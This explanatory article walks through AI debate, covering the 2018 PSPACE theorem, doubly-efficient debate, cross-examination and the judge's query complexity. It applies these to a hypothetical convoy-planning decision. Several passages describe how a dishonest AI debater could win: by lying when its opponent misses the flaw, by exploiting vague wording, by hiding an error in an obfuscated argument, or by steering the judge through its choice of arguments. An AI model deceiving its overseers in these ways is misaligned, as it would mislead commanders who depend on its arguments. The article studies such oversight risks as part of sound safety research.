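# Theoretical guarantees of AI debate applied to military planning

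## What is AI debate, and what would it be asked to do with a military plan?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue about a claim, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. They argued, by analogy with complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are to solve), that a judge of modest ability could reach correct verdicts on questions far too hard for that judge to answer alone.

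Military commanders already have to decide on plans they cannot fully check. Suppose a garrison on an island will run out of supplies in 30 days, and a convoy can reach it by a northern or a southern route. The plan for the voyage depends on ship speeds, fuel, port schedules, weather, intelligence reports and guesses about what the enemy will do next. The commander must approve or reject the plan and is responsible for the result, but has no time to audit it. If an AI system wrote the plan, even the staff may be unable to follow its reasoning. In a debate, a second AI system would look for flaws in the plan, and the commander would have to judge only the point on which the two systems end up disagreeing.

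### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues begin with how people supervise AI systems on easier tasks. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and the system learns by imitation. Other tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, are too hard to demonstrate, but people can recognise when they are done well. On still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out the flaws, but its objections may also be wrong, and those errors would need to be pointed out in turn. Debate continues this chain of objections until it reaches a claim that a person can assess.

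The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

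The judge also needs to be told how to choose the winner. Irving and colleagues suggest the instruction "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns, not when the judge feels sure, because a judge who felt sure of Bali at the start would have forgotten about the passport.

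The agents don't list everything that might bear on the choice, such as beaches or February temperatures. A debate follows a single line of objection and reply, and an agent that abandons its line loses. If Alice had switched to Hawaii on her second turn, Bob should have won, since Bali had already beaten Alaska. Irving and colleagues describe all the possible arguments as a tree and one debate as a path through it. If both players are strong, the path is evidence about the whole tree. They compare this to the board game Go. A novice cannot evaluate a professional's moves, but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals, and the winner is probably the better player.

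Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They reason that a liar must keep inventing statements to protect the first one, while the opponent needs to expose only one of them. They treat the claim as an empirical matter that could hold in one setting and fail in another. If it holds, an AI system that plays many debates against a copy of itself should learn that honesty wins. Otherwise, the same training would produce skilled liars, and a judge weaker than the players would have trouble noticing.

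Several detailed rules of debate matter a good deal for plans. If an answer runs to a hundred pages, the agents reveal only the passages they dispute. This works only if neither agent can fake what it reveals. They can't usefully debate how a coin landed, for example, if the coin stays covered. An agent may also answer that the question is too hard to settle, and can win by defending that position. When an argument adds up many pieces of weak evidence, the agents can attach a level of confidence to each piece, so that an opponent can fairly attack a weak point only if the agent that made it overstated it. Irving and colleagues are cautious about using confidence levels, because people often find probabilistic arguments difficult to judge.

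They also stress that neither agent has to lie. The agents pick their own answers and may pick the same one, unlike lawyers and competitive debaters, who argue for the side they are given.

In the original proposal, debate is mainly a training method. After training, the agents can give their answers without debating. For a system that acts step by step, Irving and colleagues envisage one debate for each action during training. A commander considering a single plan would probably also want to hear the agents debate that plan before approving it.

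### How staffs test plans now

US forces plan according to Joint Publication 5-0 (JP 5-0), which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* describes as the keystone document for joint planning. The Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning JC5520 Syllabus* (2026), for mid-career officers, lists the 1 July 2025 edition as reading. The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* defines planning as working out how to use military capabilities to achieve objectives "within an acceptable level of risk."

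The Air Force's version of the process, which the college teaches step by step, has seven stages. The staff receives its instructions, analyses the mission, develops several candidate plans (called courses of action), wargames them, compares them, gets the commander's approval for one and writes the order. Combatant commands, the top US operational headquarters, must also offer alternatives. The 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning*, since superseded, introduced a requirement that they give the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs "multiple feasible options."

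The Air Command and Staff College lists five tests that a valid course of action must pass: acceptability, suitability, distinguishability, feasibility and completeness. Roughly, the convoy plan is acceptable if the likely losses are worth the result, and suitable if carrying it out would supply the garrison. It is distinguishable if it differs in substance from the other plans, feasible if there are enough ships, fuel and time, and complete if it covers who does what, where and when.

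The staff then wargames each candidate by playing out an action, the enemy's reaction and its own counteraction, and revises the plan to address what goes wrong. A red cell, a group that plays the enemy or attacks the plan's assumptions, can test the plan more aggressively than its drafters. Doctrine covers such groups under the related name "red teams", and NDU Press (2017) reported that the 2017 edition of JP 5-0 gained an appendix on them. After the staff compares the candidates, the commander makes the decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff class their doctrine as official advice and add that the commander's judgment "is paramount in all situations."

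A red cell resembles a debater, but its incentives differ. Its members must attack the plan whatever they privately think of it, so the commander learns little from the mere fact that they object. A debating agent that finds no flaw can endorse the plan, and it gains nothing by raising an objection that its opponent can refute. A red cell's members are also human and read about as fast as everyone else in the headquarters, and real plans are long. The college has its students read sixteen pages of US Central Command's 2003 operation plan 1003V and skim about fifty more.

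Of the five tests, completeness is the easiest to apply, since a careful reader can see whether the plan leaves something out. Planners can check much of feasibility with arithmetic. Acceptability is harder to judge because it depends on what the enemy will do and on how one weighs losing a ship against leaving a garrison hungry.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation defined this sort of difficulty, which they call deep uncertainty, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how the system works, the probabilities to put into that model, or the value of the possible outcomes. Roulette is uncertain but not deeply uncertain, because everyone accepts the odds and the payouts. The convoy decision can be deeply uncertain in all three ways. Staff officers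 may disagree about how the enemy's submarine commanders choose their patrol areas (the model), about the chance of meeting a submarine on the southern route (the probability), and about how many ships the garrison is worth (the value). More data might narrow the disagreement about the probability but would do little to settle the one about the value.

### How far AI planning has come

AI systems already draft military plans, though most of the public evidence comes from trials. *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, an experimental Army Research Laboratory platform that generates and compares courses of action. Leaders can convey their intent to it by drawing on a shared map. The laboratory hopes to cut planning time "from days or hours to seconds." COA-GPT took part in Project Convergence Capstone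 6, a large Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California, scheduled for 17 to 29 July 2026. The laboratory's account, published on 24 July, gives no measurements of speed or plan quality.

Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026), in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, tested whether language models know enough to discuss strategy. They gave four commercial models the oral examination that the college's senior officers take at the end of their core courses. Three faculty panels questioned each model by voice in February and March 2026. The panels chose from the same slate of questions they use for students and followed up as they saw fit. All four models passed. On a scale where 4.33 is an A+, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 3.98, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.2 each averaged 3.38, and Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.28.

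Only eight examiners took part, and all knew they were grading machines. Their comments ranged from "barely passing" to "among the best students I've seen in five years," a wide spread for people applying one rubric. That spread matters for debate, where the verdict depends entirely on the judge. The questioning also revealed errors. ChatGPT presented an outdated procurement process as current and invented a reference to the college's curriculum, and Gemini confused the Army's operating concept with the joint one. The examiners caught these errors because they were experts, but a commander judging a debate would often have to rely on the rival system to catch them. Boyce and colleagues conclude that the exam shows strategic knowledge but does not replicate the judgment that command requires.

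*AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) gives a less favourable but probably more useful account from a working headquarters. Denzel writes as a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, where he and his colleagues used language models throughout live campaign planning. They mostly used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on classified networks, through a military data platform called the Maven Smart System, and they experimented with models from OpenAI and others through a service called Ask Sage. The models were good at absorbing guidance, reorganising material and drafting. When the planners asked for a single framework to describe the command's roles, the models kept producing tidy ones, but each broke down in a different place, usually because it promoted one role at the expense of another.

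New frameworks were easy to generate, so Denzel's team produced several and looked for the point where each failed. These failures led the planners to advise the commander to accept three separate roles instead of forcing them into one. Denzel worries about staffs that skip this work, because a coherent plan can look good enough to brief before anyone has decided what matters most. In his view, no analysis can make that decision, because commanders assert priorities rather than find them in the data. He does not use the term "deep uncertainty", but he is describing the disagreement over values in the RAND definition, arising during a planning cycle. His evidence is his own experience as a practitioner, with no comparison group, and he speaks for himself, not the command.

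In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) compared how people performed with and without advice from a language-model assistant. Ten employees of CAE, a simulation company, defended a simulated site against intruders and other threats. None had military experience. One model wrote a full course of action in about two minutes at the start, a lighter one turned it into a suggested next step within about ten seconds whenever the situation changed, and a third answered questions. The advice was credible, but the participants resolved threats no better and no faster with it. They did not consult it much and found it distracting, especially in the harder condition, which had fourteen threats that could overlap instead of five in sequence.

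The study tested ten civilians on an early prototype, so it cannot show how trained staff officers would do with a newer one. The result is still relevant to debate, because a debate helps a judge only if the judge pays attention to it, and in the busiest phase of an operation the judge may not read even sound arguments on a screen.

None of these four projects sets two AI planners against each other in front of a judge. COA-GPT compares options, and in the Japanese project the criticism came from human staff. None of the four accounts mentions an armed force that uses formal debate between AI planners, but this is weak evidence that none does, because much of this work happens on classified networks.

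### The convoy before the judge

The convoy shows what such a debate might look like. Loading takes until day 8. The northern route then takes nine days and passes within missile range of an enemy-held coast, so the ships would arrive on day 17 if they survived. The southern route takes sixteen days through open water. The ships would refuel once at sea, halfway, on day 16, and arrive on day 24. AI planner A proposes the southern route. The commander asks both planners whether to approve A's plan, and AI planner B, which could have agreed, answers no. The garrison needs supplies either way, so rejecting the southern plan means sending the ships north.

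B challenges the refuelling. The tanker that the plan relies on is in dock until day 20 and needs three more days to reach the meeting point. The convoy would refuel on day 23 instead of day 16 and arrive on day 31, one day too late. A replies that a second tanker, now in an allied port, can be at the meeting point by day 17, so the convoy would reach the island on day 25. B answers that this tanker is under contract to another fleet until day 21.

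A staff officer can now settle the dispute by telephoning the port to check whether the contract exists, so the commander never has to audit the plan. The last and smallest claim in a debate, which the judge must decide directly, is called the leaf question. If the contract exists, B wins and the commander rejects the plan. If it does not, A wins, and the commander also has some reason to trust the rest of the plan, assuming that a capable B would have attacked its weakest part.

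B could instead have opened by claiming that the enemy will expect the convoy to avoid the missiles and will move its submarines south before the ships sail. A might reply that the submarines will stay north to guard the coast. They can argue over last month's patrols, or over how the enemy responded to an earlier convoy, and the commander can check some of those facts. But the verdict depends on a claim about a decision the enemy may not have made yet, which the commander can't check by calling anyone. B could still argue that no one can know what the enemy will do. The commander would then have to judge whether that claim is justified, and the ships are due to sail on day 8 either way.

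## What do the theorems prove, and what do they assume?

The dispute over the tanker narrowed until a telephone call could settle it. Real disputes often don't, and a losing debater has an incentive to keep the argument broad. The theorems about debate identify classes of problems for which the rules force the debaters to narrow the argument to something the judge can check, and the honest side can then win. The theorems come from complexity theory, so they treat the debaters and the judge as computer programs and measure a problem's difficulty by how quickly the time or memory it needs grows with the length of the question.

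### P, NP and PSPACE

A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. Complexity theorists treat such programs as practical, unlike programs whose running time grows exponentially. For a question of length n = 30, a program that takes n² steps needs 900, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than a billion.

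P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time program can solve. Whether the tanker can hold enough fuel for the convoy is in P, because a program can add up the convoy's fuel needs and compare the total with the tanker's capacity. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which such a program can check a proposed solution, although finding one may be far harder. Whether a thousand crates of different sizes will fit into five ships is in NP, because a program can quickly check whether a given loading plan works.

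PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues give the example of perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A computer could work through every possible game one at a time and remember only the current one, so it would need little memory but would take far too long to finish. PSPACE contains both P and NP, and most theorists believe it is much larger than either, though nobody has proved it.

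These classes correspond to ways of supervising an AI system. A polynomial-time judge can train the system to solve problems in P by supplying the answers, and problems in NP by only checking the system's answers. Each turn of objection and reply extends supervision further, and debate covers all of PSPACE when the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question.

### The 2018 theorem

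Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program. They prove that for every problem in PSPACE, there is such a judge for which a debate of polynomially many moves ends in the right answer if both sides play optimally.

The proof builds on a textbook result. Any yes-or-no question in PSPACE has an equivalent statement of the following form: there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move such that, for every further reply, and so on, a simple check succeeds at the end. In symbols, with q for the question, H for the check, ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every":

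∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

A debate turns this statement into a game. A argues that the answer is yes and chooses the moves that follow "there is", while B argues that it is no and chooses the moves that follow "for every". The judge then runs H once on the moves they made. If the statement is true, A can always win, because at each turn A has a move that works against every reply. If it is false, B has a winning reply to whatever A plays. Staff wargaming is similar, with the enemy in B's role.

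The judge checks only one of the many debates that could occur. If a debate lasts 20 turns and each turn offers ten options, there are 10²⁰ possible debates, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all.

But if B overlooks the winning reply, A wins with a false answer and the judge cannot tell. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which they may need because finding the best move can mean searching the whole tree of possible debates.

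The theorem also lets someone pick the judge to suit the problem after the problem is set. There is much less choice with a human judge. Irving and colleagues infer that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits debate in practice, but they leave open whether people are above that threshold.

### Halving a disputed claim

Irving and colleagues illustrate such a debate with the problem of counting prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Checking whether one number is prime is quick, but counting all the primes below a very large number is not, because there are so many numbers to check.

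In the debate, A states the total and how many of the primes fall in the lower half of the range. Subtraction gives the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and B names that half. A then splits it in the same way, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge tests.

There are six primes up to 16, namely 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose A claims there are seven. The debate could go like this:

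| Round | Claim in dispute | How A splits it | Half that B calls false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 1 from 9 to 12, 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 3 | 2 primes from 13 to 16 | 1 from 13 to 14, 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 4 | 1 prime from 15 to 16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, so A loses. A could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but had to put it somewhere because the halves must add up to the total. If A had truthfully said six, B would have had no false half to pick, and A could have defended either half down to the last number.

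The judge only adds, subtracts and tests one number. The debaters have a much harder job because B must know which half is false, and the theorem doesn't account for the computation this takes. For numbers of up to 200 bits (binary digits), the debate takes 200 rounds, but the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could carry out.

The same method works for a simulation if it is deterministic, meaning that each state fixes the next one exactly. A and B agree on the starting state and on the rule for a single step, but disagree about the final state. A states what the state is at the midpoint. If A's final state is wrong, either the midpoint doesn't follow from the start or the end doesn't follow from the midpoint. B picks the half it disputes, A states the midpoint of that half, and they repeat this until one step is left. The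 judge applies the rule to that step and sees who was right.

Each round halves the number of steps in dispute. In a simulation of a million steps, 500,000 remain after one round, fewer than 1,000 after ten, and one after about 20. A simulation twice as long needs only one more round.

The convoy's fuel ledger is a simulation of this kind. The southern passage lasts sixteen days, or 384 hours. A program could compute each ship's position and remaining fuel for every hour from its planned speed and fuel consumption. If A and B disagreed about how much fuel would be left on arrival, A would first state the position and fuel of every ship at hour 192, the planned time of refuelling. After nine rounds they would be arguing about one hour. The staff might find that A had a ship burning three tonnes in that hour when the fuel tables give four at that speed. This would check whether the ledger follows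 from the plan's own figures, but not whether the sea will be calm enough to keep to the planned speed.

The halving protocol fails when the simulation involves chance. If the simulation included random weather, for example, A could choose a sequence of weather that is plausible hour by hour but extremely unlikely as a whole, and B would have no single false step to point to. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

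Irving and colleagues also considered debates too long for anyone to follow in full. In theory, debate can still solve any problem in PSPACE when the judge sees only a few consecutive statements at a time, as long as each statement is reasonably short. That might suit a headquarters where officers change shifts every few hours, but Irving and colleagues suspect that people would judge less well under such conditions.

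"AI safety via debate" cautions that its "complexity class arguments are analogies only" and does not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. It takes the theorem to suggest that a weak judge need not be what limits a system. The limits could instead lie in the system's capabilities and how well people can train it.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Five years later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras tried to make the model more realistic in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In slides for a conference talk, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the earlier version left out noise in human judgement and the number of judgements a debate would need, and allowed the honest debater unlimited computation. They wanted the honest debater to win even against a liar with unlimited computing power, while using about as much computation as solving the problem directly.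 "Doubly efficient" means that they limit the effort of both the honest debater and the judge.

The theorems represent human judgement by an oracle, a source that answers any single yes-or-no question in one step. The oracle can also stand for a web search or a sensor reading. The computation under debate is a program that may consult the oracle as it runs and can be written as a list of instructions in ordinary language. An instruction such as "exclude any port where the tanker could not safely berth" would query the oracle about each port. The theorems assume that a person's answers to such questions are correct.

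When consulting the oracle, a debater predicts what a person would say, using what it learned in training. Only the judge's questions go to actual people, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues can measure how much human input a debate needs by counting those questions alone.

The theorems set two conditions for a successful protocol. Completeness requires that an honest defender of a true claim persuades the judge with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does. Soundness requires that a defender of a false claim, whatever it does, persuades the judge with probability at most s when the opponent is honest. Here c must be above one half and s below it. In the basic theorems nothing is random, so c is 1 and s is 0, and the honest side always wins. A further theorem allows for noisy oracles, but the protocol then needs more resources, depending on how far small errors can shift the final result.

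Brown-Cohen and colleagues make two AI systems compete because questioning a single system would not be enough when a computation depends on human judgement. Complexity theorists had already proved that a polynomial-time judge can verify any PSPACE computation by questioning one powerful but untrusted party. But that proof needs a mathematically exact description of the computation, and human judgement has none. Treating human judgement as a black box does not solve the problem, because the result does not hold in general for programs that can consult one.

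The first theorem (Theorem 5.1) adapts the halving protocol to the new model. For a program that runs for T steps and uses S units of memory, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, which is little more than running the program once. The judge needs time proportional to S log T and asks the oracle a fixed number of questions, however large the problem is. For a program of a million steps, the judge looks over about 20 descriptions of the program's state, checks one step between two of them, and asks a person at most one question.

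But a state description can be long. If the program tracks every crate in the convoy, each description lists every crate. The second theorem (Theorem 5.3) removes this problem.

### Cross-examination

The protocol behind Theorem 5.3 takes three moves:

1. A writes out the complete record of the computation, step by step.
2. B points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and decides whether it is correct, asking the oracle at most one question.

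If the record reaches a false conclusion, at least one of its steps must be wrong. An honest B can run the program, compare its results with A's record and find the error. If the record is correct, B has no error to point to. Both debaters still need time proportional to T log T. The judge's time now depends on the length of a single question to the oracle and only slightly on T, and no longer depends on the amount of memory.

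The judge never reads most of the record. It could equally well ask a fresh copy of A what the record contains at the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define cross-examination as letting either debater or the judge question independent copies of the debaters that can't communicate with one another. This is easy with language models, because one can question the same model after removing the earlier debate from its input.

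Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how they arrived at the idea at OpenAI in late 2019. In their debates between people, the dishonest side kept exploiting vague wording. When the opponent attacked one part of an argument, the dishonest debater claimed to have meant whatever was most convenient for that part. Questioning a copy of the debater from the moment it made the original statement prevents this. A liar must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the honest side a fixed argument to attack, or risk having two copies contradict each other.

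Suppose planner A has not settled on a speed for the tanker. If B disputes the arrival date, a speed of 18 knots helps A's case. If B disputes how much fuel the tanker will have left to transfer, 12 knots is better for A. B can ask two copies of A for the speed, one in each context. If both say 18 knots, B attacks the fuel figures. If the answers differ, B shows both to the commander.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate with unlimited debaters from PSPACE to the class NEXP, as Barnes and colleagues note. NEXP contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long, too long for a judge to read or a debater to recite. Independent copies of a debater can be questioned about any part of such a solution, which holds the debater to a single version of the whole. Doubly-efficient debate uses the same technique, but only to spare the judge from reading a record that the debaters can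 write out in full.

### A plan as the witness

Both theorems so far concern a program that everyone agrees on before the debate. A commander more often has a goal and needs someone to propose a way to reach it. Theorem 7.1 covers this case. Debater A first proposes a checkable solution, which complexity theorists call a witness, and the debate then runs as before on the program that checks it. The judge again asks the oracle only a constant number of questions.

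Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this class of problems arguably the most important for safety, because it includes cases where an AI system proposes a plan and argues at length that carrying it out will have the intended result. In their example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. The witness is a plan for reviewing the published studies, together with a justification of each step. The checking program goes through the plan and its justification to see that every step is clearly correct, and then executes the plan.

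For the convoy, the question would include the ships, ports, stocks and intelligence reports. The witness would be A's southern plan, with its reasons set out day by day. The checking program would be a list of tests the staff had agreed on beforehand, such as whether each ship has enough fuel for each leg and whether every movement depends on an available vessel. B would point to one entry that fails, and the commander would rule on that entry.

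The verdict covers exactly what the tests cover. If the plan passes, it satisfies the staff's list, but a northern plan might satisfy it too and lose fewer ships. To learn which plan is better, the staff would have to write the comparison into the list. In the caffeine example, an AI system can carry out a literature review during the debate, so the checking program can include the result, but nobody can sail the convoy during the debate, so there the program can check only the justification.

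Theorem 7.1 assumes that A already has a witness and leaves out the difficulty of finding it. If a sound plan exists but A fails to think of it, the debate can show that the plan A offers instead is bad, but it won't produce the sound one.

### Why people must be able to check the whole argument

The judge looks at one step, but B could have chosen any of them, so a person must be able to judge every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key requirement and a limitation of their results. The AI system must be able to write out its reasoning, however long, in a form that careful human analysis could fully verify. Debate then saves people from having to check it all. If A's case included a step that no person could assess, B could point to it and the oracle could not answer.

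*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the 2023 paper, argues that any AI reasoning should have a version in human-sized steps that people could check, and that this version should be only polynomially longer. The argument relies on the extended Church–Turing thesis, a widely held hypothesis that a standard computer can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. The thesis applies because human judgement and whatever the AI system does are both computations.

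But polynomial growth can still make an argument too long to be practical. If the version a person can check is the square of the original length, an AI argument of 10,000 steps becomes one of 100 million. The companion post gives the example of a language model that has learned an efficient rule of thumb from its training data. The only justification a person could check might be as long as the data itself. Similarly, an AI planner that had read ten years of patrol reports might conclude in a few steps that the enemy's submarines will stay north, but it might have to go through the reports one by one to justify this to an officer.

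A can avoid writing out the full argument by expanding only the part in dispute. A writes the short version, B picks a step, A expands that step into human-sized ones, and B picks one of those. If each of the 10,000 steps expands into another 10,000, A writes 20,000 steps instead of 100 million. But B may know that the short version contains an error without being able to tell where it is, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Later protocols try to address it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes one of them, and describes doubly-efficient debate as a solution for a more limited class of problems than the 2018 theorem covers.

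### How much the judge has to read

The judge can still have a lot to read even when a debate requires only a constant number of questions to a person. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this reading by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate transcript together, that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict.

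The basic construction uses a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that computes the answer. Debater A writes down the output of every gate. Debater B writes the number of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads B's number, then A's values for that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, B's number takes log₂ s bits and the three values take one bit each, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits in total, or about 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates.

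The same method works on the judge's own reasoning. Suppose the judge would normally read a whole debate and apply a complicated rule to decide the winner. A can instead write out every step of that calculation and B can point to an error, so the judge checks only one step. The paper uses this method to prove that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slight enlargement of PSPACE that allows the program some fixed advice for each question length. Debate with a judge who reads this little can therefore still decide every problem covered by the 2018 theorem.

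The judge must also read at least log n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the question. A judge who reads 19 bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can reach at most 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) different positions across all the values those bits could take. If the answer depends on each of a million bits, the judge could never read some of them. Letting the judge choose at random lowers the minimum by no more than about three bits.

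The paper estimates that a question of a million bits would take about 20 queries in practice, however complex the problem. That is close to the lower limit, and the general proof allows for somewhat more. For example, if the judge's rule needed a circuit of n² gates, the formula would give about 43 bits.

These bit counts don't measure how many minutes a commander would need. The debaters in this model again have unlimited computing power, and A may have to write a far longer transcript so that the judge can read less of it. Each bit is also a yes or no whose meaning the judge already knows, whereas an officer who reads one line of a fuel ledger needs to know which ship it refers to and what the columns mean. The paper leaves open how many queries a debate would need if some of them concerned human values, and whether debates between real language models would come near these figures.

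### The assumptions, applied to the convoy

All these theorems establish that a winning honest strategy exists. They do not show that training will produce a debater that uses it, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) reports very little previous work on learning in debate. The theorems also do not cover everything the judge takes away from a debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can often choose among several winning arguments and can use that choice to convey something beyond the verdict. Planner A might win the tanker dispute fairly with arguments that also incline the commander toward southern routes next time.

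The table sets out what the theorems take for granted and what each assumption would require of the convoy debate.

| Assumption | What the theorems need | What it means for the convoy |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable leaf question | The judge can decide the last disputed step directly. | The staff can telephone the port about the tanker's contract. If the dispute ends on where the enemy will send its submarines, someone must be able to answer that before the ships sail on day 8. |
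| Reliable oracle | In the deterministic theorems, every question to the oracle gets one fixed answer, and that answer counts as the truth. | The port official must know about the contract and report it accurately. Where the question calls for judgement, such as whether a risk is acceptable, the officer's answer becomes the standard of correctness. |
| Able honest debater | The honest side can work through the whole computation and predict how the judge would answer at each step. In the 2018 theorem it has unlimited computing power. | B needs the same schedules, fuel tables and intelligence reports as A, and enough time and skill to find the false entry in A's plan. |
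| Equilibrium play | In the 2018 theorem both sides play optimally. In doubly-efficient debate the honest side follows a strategy that wins against any opponent. | B must attack a real flaw if there is one and endorse the plan if there is none. A must defend a sound plan as well as it can be defended. |
| Bounded length | The debate reaches a leaf question within a limited number of moves. For doubly-efficient debate, the debaters must also be able to write out the full argument in steps that people could check. | An hourly fuel ledger for the southern passage takes nine rounds of halving. A forecast drawn from ten years of patrol reports must also fit into steps that officers could follow, and A must be able to write them all down. |

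## Can the judge check a single step of a military plan?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee the verdict that people would reach if they could study the whole argument for as long as they liked. The convoy's commander could therefore learn from an afternoon's debate what a patient staff would conclude after months of work. If that staff would have been wrong, the debate's verdict will be wrong too, and the convoy could still lose ships.

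In their caffeine example, debater A leaves out a study because it has a clear flaw, and states the probability that a person would agree, say three-quarters. If B objects, the judge asks human raters. A wins if the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters, and otherwise B wins. So A has to predict the raters' answers, and a flaw that no rater can see doesn't count as a reason to leave out a study.

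When a dispute comes down to something measurable, such as how much fuel is in a tank, an instrument can settle it without raters, and the verdict is as accurate as the instrument. But many claims in a military plan can't be measured this way.

### Judgement as the standard

The best defence of this standard is that commanders already act on judgement. No staff process certifies that a plan will work, and a red cell or a wargame also ends in somebody's opinion. If debate gives the commander the staff's considered opinion sooner, on a plan too long for the staff to read, that is an improvement even though the staff is fallible. Some questions, such as how many ships the garrison is worth, also have no answer apart from judgement.

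Debate can go wrong when the staff shares a false belief. Suppose everyone at headquarters wrongly believes that the enemy's submarines can't operate in the shallow water along part of the southern route. Planner A can base its plan on this belief because the staff is likely to accept it. Planner B may be able to identify the mistake, but it wins only if it can change the staff's mind during the debate. Irving and colleagues discuss this problem as belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. B's rebuttal may depend on premises that both AI systems accept but the judge doesn't. More study would help if it could reveal the mistake to the staff. Otherwise, the debate leads to the same mistake that further study would, only sooner, and the commander may trust the conclusion more because it survived a challenge.

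What the staff can observe limits which mistakes it can discover. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate a coin flip if the coin stays covered. A military plan can depend on two kinds of things the staff can't observe. Some are facts the enemy hides, like a coin under a cup. Others haven't happened yet, such as an order the enemy hasn't given, and are more like a coin nobody has tossed.

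The convoy's leaf questions fall into four kinds:

| Kind of question | Example | Who could answer it | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts open to inspection | Is the island's pier deep enough for the loaded ships? | Harbour staff and ships' engineers | Within hours |
| Rules and law | May the convoy cross a neutral state's waters? | The command's legal adviser, and the neutral government if the convoy needs permission | Hours for an opinion, perhaps days for permission |
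| Outputs of combat models | How many ships would missiles sink on the northern route? | Modelling staff can rerun the model, but only a real passage would test it | Hours for the rerun, about day 17 for the passage |
| Enemy intention | Will the submarines move south while the convoy is at sea? | Intelligence analysts can estimate a probability | Before day 8 for the estimate, up to day 24 for the answer |

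### Facts and rules

Facts about the convoy's own ships and ports suit debate best. An engineer can read a ship's draught (the depth of its hull below the waterline) from marks on the hull, and the harbour staff can measure the depth of the water at the pier. The remaining errors come mostly from old records and careless readings, and B can ask for a fresh reading. That reading should come from the harbour, not from either planner, who could fake it.

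Claims about range are harder to check. The staff can calculate the range of the convoy's ships from their fuel and speed. The range of the enemy's coastal missiles is also a definite number, but the staff has only intelligence estimates of it. A claim about missile range may therefore look like an entry in a fuel table, even though the judge can't check it against the true value.

Legal questions fit the theorems differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' motivating example is an AI system that drafts a law or a contract. Human judgement defines what is correct in such cases, in the worst case the judgement of an actual court. If the competent authority rules that the convoy may cross neutral waters, that largely settles the matter. A legal adviser can only predict that ruling, but usually has texts and precedents to base the prediction on.

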